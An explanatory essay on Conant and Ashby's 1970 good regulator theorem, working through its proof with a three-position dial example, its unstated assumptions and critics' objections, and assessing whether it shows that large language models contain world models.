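# What the Good Regulator Theorem Does and Does Not Show About Language Models

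## What is the good regulator theorem, and why does it come up in arguments about language models?

The good regulator theorem is a mathematical result about how one system can control another. Conant and Ashby (1970) proved in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* that the simplest optimal regulator takes the same action whenever the system it regulates is in a given state. Roger Conant was an information engineer at the University of Illinois, and W. Ross Ashby was an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the science of control in animals and machines.

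The title of their paper makes a much broader claim than that, and the title is what most people remember. Writers in neuroscience, robotics and artificial intelligence cite the theorem as proof that any capable system must contain a model of its world. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are capable at many things, so the theorem comes up in the long debate over whether they model the world or only the text that people have written about it.

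### Regulation in the 1970 paper

The mathematician Norbert Wiener defined cybernetics in 1948 as the study of "control and communication in the animal and the machine". *Requisite Complexity*, Crutchfield's modern commentary on Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, takes this phrase as the background to their work. The idea was that one body of theory could cover a thermostat, an airport control tower and a brain, because all of them regulate. To regulate is to keep some outcome under control while other things disturb it. A cow regulates when it keeps its blood at a constant temperature in an icy wind.

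Conant and Ashby illustrate the parts of the process with a hunter shooting at a pheasant. The disturbances are the bird's angle of approach, the hunter's posture, the wind and the light. The regulator, R, is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and the system, S, is everything else in the motion of bird and gun. Together, S and R determine the outcome, Z, which is a hit or a miss. The hunter is a good regulator if the shot hits the bird whatever the disturbances are.

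That is the everyday notion of success, in which some outcomes count as good and the regulator's job is to secure them. For the theorem itself, Conant and Ashby used a different measure, the entropy of the outcome, written H(Z), which is how unpredictable the outcome is, in bits. They preferred it because it works even when one can only sort outcomes into kinds, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A hunter who hits half the time produces one bit of entropy per shot, one who hits nine times in ten produces about 0.47 bits, and one who always hits produces none. A hunter who always misses also produces none. Conant and Ashby call a regulator "optimal" if it makes H(Z) as small as possible, whether or not the outcome is desirable.

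The simplest optimal regulators have no leftover randomness. A short proof shows that each of them follows a mapping, a rule that assigns one output to each input. Such a hunter always does the same thing when the bird, the gun and the wind are in the same state.

### From optional to compulsory

By 1970 engineers and scientists were building models of many complicated systems. Conant and Ashby mention the air traffic around New York, the flow of money among banking centres and the hormones of the pregnant sheep. Such models might help, but nobody had shown that they were necessary, so a sponsor could always object that another approach was better and the model a waste of money. With a proof that regulation requires a model, the designer of an airport's traffic control could stop worrying about that objection and would know to begin by building a model.

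Conant and Ashby were also writing for people who study the brain. In 1943 the psychologist Kenneth Craik had suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of the outside world in its head and try out actions on it before taking them. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* treats this suggestion as the origin of the modern term "world model". As far as Conant and Ashby knew, people had proposed only that the brain might build models. They wanted to prove that it "must", and thought they had. They wrote that the theorem's first effect was "to change the status of model-making from optional to compulsory".

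Conant and Ashby warned that their title needed qualifications, and their abstract confines the result to regulators that are as successful and as simple as possible. Later writers have often dropped these qualifications. Thobani collects examples in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. One is a paper of advice for new graduate students in robotics, which cites the theorem as showing that learning an optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) means learning a model. *Connecting the good regulator theorem with semantics* applies the theorem to AI, inferring that a very powerful intruder-detecting robot must be able to model many different contingencies.

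Even writers who want to limit the theorem's reach may accept the strong version. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the use of the theorem as an argument for machine consciousness, yet grants entirely that regulation needs an internal model. It also words the theorem as the claim that a good regulator must "contain" a model, whereas the 1970 title uses "be". The difference matters because a thing can be a model of something, in a loose sense, without having any part that one could identify as the model.

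### What language models do, and what people dispute

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that this one comes next:

P(wₙ | w₁, w₂, …, wₙ₋₁)

After "the hunter fired at the", a good model gives "pheasant" a substantial probability and "although" almost none. During training, a computer runs the model over a huge amount of text, compares its probabilities with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the numbers inside the network to make that token more probable. This task is called next-token prediction. To produce text, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats. After next-token training, developers usually train the model further, for instance by rewarding good answers,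 but this builds mostly on what the model learned from next-token prediction.

None of this settles what happens inside the network. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, holds that predicting text accurately requires understanding what the text is about. Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, quotes his reason, which is that the text "is actually a projection of the world". The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone working out a sum is not thinking about reproduction. Similarly, prediction may be the task that shaped a network without being a good description of how the network works.

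Others think language models work in a much shallower way. Mitchell cites Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University among those who attribute the models' success to something closer to approximate retrieval from a vast store of memorised text. She also explains why a good score is weak evidence, using the example of a network trained to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones. It did well on photographs like those in its training set, but it had learned that photographs of malignant lesions more often included a ruler. In a 2022 survey, researchers in language processing split almost evenly over whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense.

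It is hard to decide between these views from a model's text, because surface statistics and a grasp of meaning can both yield plausible sentences, as *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) points out. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give a clear example of successful prediction without a model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and they see no use in calling that a model of the game.

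A network's failures can also mislead us about what it has learned. In 2024 Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the turns of taxis in Manhattan. They reconstructed a street map from the best network's outputs, and it looked nothing like the city. They concluded that the network was very far from having recovered the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, then examined the inside of that network and found a highly accurate map of the streets. The network failed to track its position on that map when routes were unusual.

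So a language model's behaviour is a poor guide to what is inside it, and looking inside is slow and difficult. The good regulator theorem is attractive here because, if success at regulation guaranteed a model, we could establish that a language model has a world model just by watching it succeed.

### Three things "model" can mean

Conant and Ashby knew that the word "model" would cause trouble. They began with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral, which anyone would call a model, and moved in small steps to a relief map of Switzerland with exaggerated mountains, a subway map that shows only the connections, and relations that only mathematics can describe. They found no natural boundary where models stop. They even remarked that adjusting the definitions could seemingly make almost any assertion true, including their own title. They then chose one definition that they thought worth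 a theorem, but arguments about language models mostly rely on other definitions.

In the theorem, a model is a mapping from the states of the system to the actions of the regulator. The regulator's actions are, in Conant and Ashby's words, "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". A hunter would satisfy this with a fixed response to each situation, such as swinging high to the left when the bird is high on the left. A printed table with one row per situation would also satisfy it. The mapping may assign the same action to many states, and it need not involve any stored information about the bird beyond what the response reveals.

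A model can also be an internal representation of the current state, located between input and output. For example, activity in the hunter's brain carries the bird's position, and the rest of the brain can use it to aim or to tell a companion where to look. Li and colleagues define a world model for neural networks along these lines. They require a simple function, such as a linear one, that maps the network's internal activity to a simplified description of the world. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner with an internal state that matches its location on a floor plan. They deliberately don't require the network to predict the effects of actions.

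In the remaining sense, a model predicts how the state will change. A hunter has to aim ahead of a moving pheasant, and one with a model of this kind could keep the gun on course while blinking. Thobani regards something like this as part of what people want from a model, which should stand in for its target and allow predictions even when no information is arriving from the target. Craik had the same idea in mind. So does LeCun, who defines a world model as something that lets an agent predict the results of its own actions, as quoted in ABC News' *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI* (2026).

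Mitchell relays a comparison by Jacob Andreas of MIT that helps distinguish these. A look-up table about the solar system contains answers only to questions somebody has already entered. A map shows which planet is closest to the Sun, but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model with moving planets, can show that, but not how the Earth's orbit would change if the Sun were five percent heavier, which requires a simulator. Roughly, the theorem's mapping corresponds to the look-up table, the representation of a current state to the map, and the predictor to the orrery and the simulator. Proving that a system has such a mapping does not show that it has a representation of the current state or a predictor.

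### The popular reading as an argument

Written out as an argument, the popular reading runs as follows:

1. A capable system is a good regulator: it brings about the outcomes its tasks call for, in varied circumstances.
2. Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system.
3. Language models are capable systems.
4. Therefore language models contain models of the world.

The conclusion follows only if each term keeps the same meaning throughout the argument. The obvious concern is "model", which means a mapping in the theorem, whereas people who argue about language models want to know about representations or predictors.

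The claim that every good regulator must be a model is broader than what Conant and Ashby proved, because their theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators. The claim also assumes that a mapping counts as a model, which critics deny. If the claim fails as it stands, one can try to repair the theorem by adding conditions under which a regulator would have to retain information about the system. One can also look to newer theorems with different assumptions, which might give the result people hoped to get from the old one.

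In Conant and Ashby's theorem, a regulator responds to the state of a system, and the state and the response together determine an outcome. A language model receives text and returns probabilities for the next token. It is not obvious what the system or the outcome would be in this case, or whether predicting well counts as regulation in the theorem's sense. Anyone who applies the theorem to language models has to answer these questions, and the answers need to be more precise if the theorem is offered as a proof than if it is offered only as a suggestive comparison.

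The conclusion could be true even if every step leading to it were false. Beckmann and colleagues found a map of Manhattan in a network by examining its internal activity and intervening on it, without using the good regulator theorem.

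## What exactly did Conant and Ashby prove?

Conant and Ashby proved that an optimal regulator never needs randomness. If its actions vary while the system stays in one state, the variation does not affect the outcome, and removing it leaves a rule with one action for each state. The proof takes a few lines of probability, but the paper is harder to read than that suggests, partly because it describes regulation one way for several pages and then proves a theorem about a simpler arrangement.

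### From good outcomes to predictable ones

Their description comes from Sommerhoff's *Analytical Biology* (1950) and has five sets. At an airport, Z contains everything that might happen, and G is the part of Z that contains the good events. R contains the events in the control tower, and S contains those in the rest of the system, such as the positions of the aircraft and the fuel left in their tanks. D contains disturbances such as snow, mechanical emergencies and changes in demand.

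A disturbance d puts the system in a state φ(d), and the tower responds with ρ(d). The response and the state then determine the outcome through a third function, ψ. The tower is a good regulator if

ψ(ρ(d), φ(d)) ∈ G for every d in D,

that is, if the outcome is good whatever the disturbance. This demands very little of the sets. Their members need not be numbers, and an event may include part of the past, so the scheme covers regulators with memory too.

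The theorem uses only R, S, Z and ψ. A probability distribution p(S) takes the place of the disturbances and gives the relative frequency of each state of the system. A conditional distribution p(R|S) takes the place of ρ. It gives, for each state s, the probability of each action r, and for the purposes of the proof there is nothing more to a regulator than this distribution. The probability of an outcome z is then

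p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s), summed over every pair (r, s) for which ψ(r, s) = z,

and the entropy of the outcome is

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), summed over every z.

Without G, success needs a new definition, and Conant and Ashby chose the smallest possible H(Z). They acknowledged that a mathematician could construct cases in which this criterion conflicts with a more familiar one, a small root-mean-square error. A commenter on John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), which goes through the proof, objected that a regulator could do nothing, let the streets fill with garbage, and count as good because the result was so predictable. Another commenter replied that Conant and Ashby define success openly, and that their regulator is good at keeping the outcome regular. Both commenters are right, because the paper states its definition clearly but the airport and hunter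 examples lead readers to expect a different one.

### A dial with three positions

Imagine a dial with positions 0, 1 and 2. Something outside our control turns it by S notches from position 0, and a regulator then turns it by R further notches, going past 2 back to 0. The final position is the outcome:

Z = (S + R) mod 3,

where "mod 3" means the remainder after division by 3. Let S be 0 half of the time, 1 a quarter of the time and 2 a quarter of the time. The table gives the results of four rules that the regulator might follow.

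| Rule | Action if S = 0 | Action if S = 1 | Action if S = 2 | Outcome | H(Z) in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | same as S | 1.5 |
| R = −S mod 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | always 0 | 0 |
| R = (1 − S) mod 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | always 1 | 0 |
| R = (2 − S) mod 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | always 2 | 0 |

With R fixed at 0, the outcome has the same entropy as the disturbance, ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits. The rule R = −S mod 3 always returns the dial to 0, which reduces the entropy to zero. Rules that always bring the dial to 1 or always to 2 do equally well. If position 0 were the only safe one, two of these three optimal regulators would fail every time. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (Harwood, 2024) makes the same point with Daniel Scholten's example of a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F.

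### The proof

Conant and Ashby proved that "the simplest optimal regulator R of a reguland S" (the thing being regulated) produces events that are "related to the events S by a mapping", h: S → R. The proof has two steps, and nearly all of the argument is in the first, a lemma.

The lemma states that for any optimal regulator, simple or not, all the actions it might take in a given state of the system lead to the same outcome. To prove it, suppose that in some state s an optimal regulator sometimes takes action r₁ and sometimes r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes, z₁ and z₂. Let z₁ be the outcome that is more probable across all states of the system, or either one if they are equally probable. Now change the regulator so that in state s it takes r₁ slightly more often and r₂ correspondingly less often. This moves a small probability Δ from z₂ to z₁ and leaves the probabilities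 of all other outcomes unchanged.

The move must lower the entropy. Write a for the original probability of z₁ and b for that of z₂, so that a is at least as large as b. Only two terms of H(Z) change, and as Δ grows the total changes at the rate

log₂ [(b − Δ) / (a + Δ)],

which is negative because the numerator is smaller than the denominator. Harwood gives a way to see this without calculus. Think of the outcome as the result of two draws, the first to settle whether it will be one of the pair z₁ and z₂ or something else, and the second to settle which. Moving probability within the pair leaves the first draw alone and makes the second more lopsided, so there is less uncertainty in total. The altered regulator therefore has a lower H(Z) than the original. But the original was optimal, so no regulator can have a lower H(Z), and the supposition must be false.

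The dial example shows the same result in numbers. Suppose the regulator follows R = −S mod 3, except that when S = 1 it tosses a coin between action 2, which brings the dial to 0, and action 0, which leaves it at 1. The dial then ends at 0 seven times in eight and at 1 one time in eight, so H(Z) is about 0.54 bits. Position 0 is the more likely outcome overall, so the recipe is to move probability towards action 2. H(Z) falls to 0 once the regulator always takes action 2 when S = 1, whereas always taking action 0 in that state would have raised it to about 0.81 bits.

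The lemma still allows an optimal regulator to choose randomly between actions in a given state, as long as those actions have the same result. The dial's three actions don't allow this, because in any one state they lead to three different positions. Adding a fourth action, "reset", which returns the dial to 0 from any position, makes it possible. When S = 0, action 0 and reset both leave the dial at 0. A regulator that tosses a coin between them in that state, and follows R = −S mod 3 in the others, has an H(Z) of 0 and is optimal, even though its action when S = 0 is unpredictable.

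The second step of the proof removes this leftover randomness. For each state, we choose any one of the actions the regulator sometimes takes there and make the regulator always take it. By the lemma, the outcome stays the same, so p(Z) and H(Z) do not change and the new regulator is also optimal. Every probability in its distribution p(R|S) is one or zero, so each state has exactly one action. This gives the mapping h from states to actions, which proves the theorem.

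### A regulator that ignores the system

In the theorem, "simplest" means only that the state fully determines the regulator's action. It doesn't matter how many different actions the regulator uses, how many states it distinguishes, or how large a mechanism it would need.

With the reset action available, the regulator can reset the dial every time, whatever S is. H(Z) is then 0, so this regulator is optimal. It has no randomness, so it is as simple as the theorem requires. The mapping h exists and assigns "reset" to all three states, so the theorem holds. By Conant and Ashby's definition, the regulator is a model of the system, even though it needs no information about the system.

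By contrast, the regulator that tossed a coin between action 0 and reset is not a model by Conant and Ashby's definition, because the state does not determine its action. But anyone who watched it could work out the state every time. Action 0 or reset means S was 0, action 2 means S was 1, and action 1 means S was 2. The mapping in the theorem runs from states to actions, so it guarantees that someone who knows the state can tell what the regulator will do. It does not guarantee that someone who sees the action can tell what the state was, which is what we usually care about when we consult a model.

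Ashby had dealt with this complication fourteen years earlier by excluding it. In Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), regulation is a game played on a table, in which the disturbance selects a row, the regulator selects a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. Ashby set aside every table with a repeated outcome in some column. In such a table the regulator need not always change its move when the disturbance changes, which Ashby thought made its game "too easy to be of interest". For the tables that remained, Ashby derived a lower limit on the entropy of the outcome. In current notation it is

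H(Z) ≥ H(D) − [H(R) − H(R|D)].

H(R|D) is the uncertainty that remains about the action once the disturbance is known, and the bracketed quantity is the information, in bits, that the regulator's actions carry about the disturbance. The inequality is a form of Ashby's law of requisite variety, which says that only variety in a regulator's responses can reduce the variety that disturbances produce. For a given variety of actions, the limit is lowest when H(R|D) is zero, meaning that the disturbance completely determines the action, and this result is already close to the 1970 theorem.

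On the original dial, no column has a repeat, and we can treat S as the disturbance. S has 1.5 bits of entropy, so bringing H(Z) to 0 requires actions that carry 1.5 bits about S, which the rule R = −S mod 3 provides. The column for reset contains the outcome 0 three times, so Ashby's condition fails, and a regulator whose actions carry no information does just as well. The 1970 theorem has no such condition, so it covers more cases than the 1956 result, but only the 1956 result requires a regulator's actions to carry information about the disturbance.

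### What kind of model

According to the abstract of the 1970 paper, a regulator that is both as successful and as simple as possible "must be isomorphic with the system being regulated". In mathematics, an isomorphism is normally an exact correspondence, in which each part of one thing matches one part of the other and the relations among the parts match too. A mapping that sends all three positions of a dial to "reset" is not an isomorphism in this sense, because it matches three positions to one action.

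Conant and Ashby had prepared for this by listing several possible meanings of "isomorphism". One, taken from Hartmanis and Stearns's work on automata, applies to machines with internal states. One machine corresponds to another if their states, inputs and outputs can be translated so that corresponding states with corresponding inputs always lead to corresponding next states and outputs. A regulator that matched its system in this sense would follow it step by step, and we could reasonably say that the regulator contained a working model. Another meaning, the "Black Box" case, ignores internal states and compares only inputs and outputs.

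The theorem delivers a relation of the second type. If ρ and σ are the mappings by which the regulator and the system each respond to a common input i, there is an h such that

ρ(i) = h[σ(i)] for every input i.

Whenever two inputs put the system in the same state, the regulator acts in the same way. Conant and Ashby describe this as essentially the Black Box form. The paper also contains a definition that would require a regulator to reproduce its system's internal workings, but the theorem is not about that definition. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes the 1970 idea of a model as something that behaves roughly like a coarse-grained version of its target. The reset regulator shows that there is no limit to how coarse that version can be.

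Conant and Ashby found that "isomorphism" has as many possible definitions as "model", so they remarked that a suitable choice of definition could make almost any title true. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth writes that the paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a mathematical paper.

### What the proof assumes

The assumptions, including some that the paper leaves unstated, are as follows.

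1. The sets R, S and Z and the function ψ stay the same throughout.
2. A given action in a given state always leads to the same outcome.
3. The states of the system have constant probabilities p(S), whatever the regulator does.
4. The regulator's action can depend on the complete state of the system, in any way whatever and at no cost.
5. Success means that H(Z) is exactly at its minimum.
6. All optimal regulators produce the same p(Z).
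7. Simplicity means that R has no randomness once S is known.

The theorem also requires two smaller conditions. Every state must have some chance of occurring, because a regulator's response to a state that never arises cannot affect H(Z), so the lemma fails for that state. H(Z) must also have a minimum, which is certain if the sets are finite.

The proof assumes that the regulator has complete access to the system's state. In the airport scheme, the tower responds to the disturbance, but in the proof, the regulator can follow any p(R|S), as though it observed the state directly. Wentworth points out that these are different problems and that Conant and Ashby do not mention the change. The theorem still applies if the regulator can work out the state exactly from its input, because it can then still follow any p(R|S). Otherwise, the theorem does not apply. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator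 Theorem* (Harwood, 2025) gives the example of a system whose state is a string of ten bits, of which the regulator receives only the first five.

Even when the input determines the state, ruling out randomness is not enough to guarantee a mapping from S to R. Suppose that two different winds leave bird and gun in the same state, and that a hunter swings left in one and right in the other with equal success. His action isn't random, because the wind determines it, but the same state now goes with two different actions, so there is no mapping. To get one, we must also take "simplest" to exclude regulators that respond differently to inputs they don't need to distinguish.

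Complete access also makes it harder to defend the assumption that action and state fix the outcome. Real systems usually have some noise. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* deals with this by redrawing the boundaries so that the noise counts as part of the disturbance. In the 1970 setting, the noise would become part of S. But the regulator has access to all of S, so it would need to know about a gust of wind that comes after the hunter has fired. Wentworth notes that the remedy works only for a regulator with incomplete information, which the original theorem does not allow.

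The theorem also applies only to regulators that achieve the exact minimum of H(Z). Suppose the regulator that holds the dial at 0 takes the wrong action once in a hundred times when S = 1. H(Z) is then about 0.025 bits, which is small enough for most practical purposes. But the regulator is not optimal and its actions do not follow a mapping, so the theorem does not apply to it. The proof contains no estimate of how close a nearly optimal regulator must come to following a mapping.

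The sixth assumption, that all optimal regulators give the same p(Z), is false for the dial. One optimal regulator always produces 0, another always 1 and another always 2, which gives three different distributions with the same entropy. Conant and Ashby knew that such cases were possible and set them aside because they would complicate the proof without essentially changing it. They were right, because the lemma compares a supposedly optimal regulator only with an altered version of itself, and the proof never compares two optimal regulators. Harwood also finds the assumption unnecessary, and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* has a proof without it. Where two actions lead to different distributions with equal entropy, either action alone does better than any mixture of the two. For example, tossing a coin each time to choose between the rule that holds the dial at 0 and the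 rule that holds it at 1 gives one bit of entropy, while either rule alone gives none. So the theorem still holds, but "the simplest optimal regulator" is misleading, because there may be many of them with different outcomes.

### The authors' own qualifications

Conant and Ashby's comments after the proof are more careful than their title. Most importantly, they wrote that some regulators are just as successful as the simplest ones and are not models. They called all of these regulators "unnecessarily complex"; the one that tossed a coin between action 0 and reset is an example. Virgo and colleagues conclude that the paper does not strictly show what its title claims, even in its own terms, since the title includes the word "every". In their closing discussion, Conant and Ashby wrote that regulators in general must model what they regulate if they conform "to the qualifications given", but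 in the next sentence they wrote, without that condition, that the brain must model its environment.

They also drew the practical lesson that anyone looking for the best regulator need only search among the mappings from S to R. The dial with its original three actions has 27 such mappings, since each of the three states can have any of the three actions. There are infinitely many possible distributions p(R|S), and the theorem allows a designer to ignore nearly all of them. This result holds whether or not a mapping deserves to be called a model.

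Conant and Ashby also comment on systems whose statistics drift. If p(S) changes slowly, the theorem holds over any period in which p(S) is roughly constant, but the best mapping may have to change from one period to the next, which they describe as a need for a "time-varying model". In the original dial, R = −S mod 3 is optimal whatever the probabilities are, but the best mapping can change if the regulator has only actions 0 and 1. It can then bring two of the three states to the same position but never all three, so it does best by leaving out a state with the lowest probability. If states 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, it can bring states 0 and 1 to position 1 and leave out state 2, which gives the minimum H(Z) of about 0.81 bits. If state 2 becomes the one that occurs half of the time, the same rule gives an H(Z) of one bit, and a rule that leaves out state 0 or state 1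 is better.

The last qualification concerns where a regulator gets its information. Conant (1969), in *The Information Transfer Required in Regulatory Processes*, distinguished cause-controlled regulators, which respond to the disturbance itself, from error-controlled regulators, which respond to its effects. The 1970 paper illustrates the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain generates more heat when the temperature of the blood falls, but it can act only after the fall. If one puts a sensitive thermometer in the brain and drives ice-cold air past the animal, however, the reading rises without first falling, because nerves in the skin have detected the cold and the body has responded before any error arose.

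Ashby explained in his 1956 book why error control can't be perfect. When someone lowers a cold flask into a water bath, the thermostat gets no information about the flask until the water begins to cool. The steadier the thermostat keeps the temperature, the less information the temperature carries about disturbances, and a perfectly steady temperature would give the thermostat nothing to respond to.

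Conant and Ashby called error control primitive and inferior, and said they would from then on consider regulation by cause, although much of their discussion would hold for both. After the proof, they made the stronger claim that the theorem applies "equally well" to both. In their diagram of error control, information about the disturbance reaches the regulator through S, and the claim is fair for such a regulator as long as it receives the complete state of S. The claim is harder to defend for an ordinary room thermostat. As Richard Kennaway objects in the comments on *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, the thermostat senses the temperature it controls, which is Z, while the theorem requires it to respond to S. Harwood answers by dividing time into steps, so that the temperature at one step is S and the temperature at the next is Z. Kennaway does not accept this,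 because a room thermostat works in continuous time.

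## Why do critics say the popular reading is too strong?

Critics mainly object that Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than the paper's title suggests, though few think the proof is wrong. The mathematician John Baez tried to explain the paper in a 2016 blog post, "The Internal Model Principle", but got stuck because it uses basic notation in unusual ways and never clearly states its hypotheses and conclusion. He instead stated what he guessed was the core of the theorem. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, read the theorem as showing only that an agent that minimises entropy has a deterministic policy, a rule with one action for each state. Even Ruffini (2025), who wants to give the idea a new basis in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, starts by observing that the existing proof covers only limited settings.

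Several separate gaps lie between that result and the claim that any capable system must contain a model of its world.

### "Every good regulator"

The theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, although its title refers to every good regulator. Thobani explains that if a system has a good regulator, then it has some good regulator whose action is a function of the state. The proof constructs this regulator from the original one, but the regulator actually in use may be the original, which need not have such a mapping. Virgo and colleagues acknowledge that Baez and Wentworth had both noticed the problem in their blog posts.

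Conant and Ashby answered that the exceptions are "unnecessarily complex". This could support a defence, since a sensible designer would avoid needless complexity and evolution might too. But Thobani doubts that "simplest" means simplest to build. A regulator that never varies may take more work to make than one that varies harmlessly. On the dial with the reset action, an easily built machine might pull either of two levers when S = 0, because both leave the dial at 0. Making it always pull the same one could require an extra part.

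The 2022 post *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* errs in the other direction by claiming that the result holds for all optimal rules, simple or not. It argues that the set of actions that work depends only on the state. That is true, but a regulator's choice from that set can depend on something else. The hunter, for example, can swing left in one wind and right in another with equal success, while the bird and gun are in the same state. The theorem therefore still needs its restriction to simple rules, and someone who has only watched a system succeed cannot tell whether the theorem applies to it.

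### Predictable outcomes and good ones

Conant and Ashby introduced a set G of good outcomes but proved their theorem about H(Z), the entropy of the outcomes. One critic commenting on Wentworth's post called this a retreat from the version that readers care about.

Wentworth sees the measure as more a choice than a flaw, and Thobani suggests a reason for that choice. In many practical cases, good outcomes are so narrowly defined that a regulator can reach them only by tightly controlling the outcome. A reviewer of Thobani's paper added that Conant and Ashby may have seen confining the outcome as the hard part and choosing where to confine it as a matter of preference. This fits the dial, because a regulator that can hold it at 1 can hold it at 2 by turning it one more notch each time. It fits the airport less well, because a good day there can go in thousands of different ways and the tower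 isn't meant to make every day alike.

Another reply, also from the comments, is to change what counts as the outcome. Suppose that only position 0 on the dial is safe. Whenever the dial ends anywhere else, somebody tosses two coins, and the results become part of the outcome. A regulator that always holds the dial at 1 now has an H(Z) of two bits, while one that always holds it at 0 still has an H(Z) of zero. In general, H(Z) becomes the entropy of the position plus the average number of tosses, so with enough tosses attached to the bad positions, minimizing H(Z) gives the best results. But the 1970 proof assumes that state and action determine the outcome, and with the tosses included they no longer do. The commenter who proposed the change conceded that the original proof does not work with it.

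Requiring good outcomes directly makes the proof shorter, but it does little to support the title's claim that a good regulator must be a model, at least in the sense most people mean. If every state has at least one action that leads to G, we can pick one such action for each state, which gives a mapping from states to actions. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* makes much the same point by treating regulation as ordinary utility maximisation with no uncertainty.

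### A regulator that already has the answer

When people say that an animal or a machine models its surroundings, they usually mean that it works out something it cannot directly observe. The regulator in the proof can respond to S itself, so it has nothing to work out. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* gives the extreme case of a regulator that copies S to its output. Even a wire that did this would count as a model in the paper's sense, however complicated S may be.

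Wentworth also offers the best reply. Let the regulator receive some other input, X, that is sufficient to determine S. The proof still works, and Wentworth thinks that this is what Conant and Ashby originally intended. To see what it adds, suppose that two people turn the dial one after the other, by X₁ and X₂ notches, and that the regulator sees both numbers but not the dial. Then

S = (X₁ + X₂) mod 3.

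There are nine possible inputs and only three states. With the original three actions, an optimal regulator must respond the same way to (0, 1), (1, 0) and (2, 2), because all three leave the dial at 1. This is a real constraint, and it looks something like inference, since the regulator behaves as though it had added the numbers. But Wentworth calls the resulting notion of a model only "a little less silly", and a printed table with nine rows would satisfy it.

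The case where the input leaves S uncertain is harder. A regulator that maximises expected utility can choose the best response to each input separately. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* explains that this doesn't work when the goal is to minimise the entropy of the outcome. Suppose a regulator sees a red or a green light, equally often, and holds the dial at 0 after red and at 1 after green. The outcome is certain given either colour, but overall it has one bit of entropy. The regulator therefore has to coordinate its responses across inputs, and Wentworth left open whether the theorem still holds with this requirement.

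Conant and Ashby said that leaving the inputs unspecified made their proof more general. But in practice, finding out what state the world is in may take most of the effort.

### A model that never changes

Thobani imagines a golfer whose putter can strike the ball at any angle from 60 to 120 degrees. The system's state is the location of the hole, and the outcome is whether the ball goes in. The ground always slopes so that the ball ends up in the hole whatever the angle, so a putter fixed at 63 degrees is a perfect regulator. Its angle is a function of the hole's location, because a constant is a function of anything, and so the putter is a model of the hole's location by the theorem's definition.

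Thobani calls this a triviality argument. Such an argument shows that a proposed definition also covers cases that plainly don't belong. One can respond by improving the definition, giving up the concept, or accepting that the concept applies much more widely than anyone supposed. Accepting the wide definition would preserve the claim in the theorem's title, but if a fixed putter models the hole, then we learn very little about the brain from learning that it models its environment.

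A defender could fairly object that the putter isn't regulating anything, since the ball would go in regardless. The objection doesn't apply to the dial, because the regulator removes all uncertainty about the outcome by resetting it, even though it takes the same action in every state.

Conant and Ashby's definition of "isomorphic" is more permissive than the word suggests. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* points out that under this definition a constant function is "isomorphic" to every function. The post wrongly attributes this to a failure of transitivity. The relation is transitive, because if A is a function of B, and B is a function of C, then A is a function of C. But the relation is not symmetric, since we can compute the putter's angle from the hole's location but not the location from the angle.

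Harwood grants that it makes some sense to call the regulator a model when the mapping assigns a different action to each state, because anyone who sees the action can then work out the state. On a generous reading, then, the theorem gives a necessary condition for being a model but not a sufficient one. Thobani's standard is much stricter. A genuine model would have to make predictions that the agent could use to guide its actions, and the putter's fixed angle makes none.

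### What happens inside

The proof describes a regulator only by the probability of each action in each state. Two machines could both follow R = −S mod 3 but work differently inside. One contains a card with three lines: for 0 do 0, for 1 do 2, for 2 do 1. The other measures S, stores the number in memory, and calculates how many notches remain before the dial returns to 0. Both have the same p(R|S), so the theorem cannot distinguish them.

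Wentworth concludes that every simplest optimal regulator gives the same outputs for the same inputs as one that first reconstructs the state and then bases its action on it. This does not show that the regulator itself reconstructs the state. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* says more bluntly that a rule for acting is mathematically just a collection of ordered pairs, and that such a collection doesn't know anything.

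One defense of the title stresses the verb "be", since a regulator might be a model without containing one. Some enactivists, who explain cognition through an organism's interactions with its surroundings and are wary of inner representations, defend the title this way. Thobani cites Ramstead, Kirchhoff and Friston, who read the theorem as saying that the controller's dynamics, including its actions, are the model. This reading is consistent, but Thobani warns that using "model" so loosely leads to the triviality problem. It also gives no reason to expect that the regulator contains a model.

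Conant and Ashby went beyond this modest position. They wrote that success in regulation implies that "a sufficiently similar model must have been built", whether deliberately or in the course of improving the regulator. They also hoped that a proof would predict "modes of brain operation" for experimenters to look for. A theorem about inputs and outputs can't make such predictions, because it gives no reason to expect the machine with the memory rather than the one with the card.

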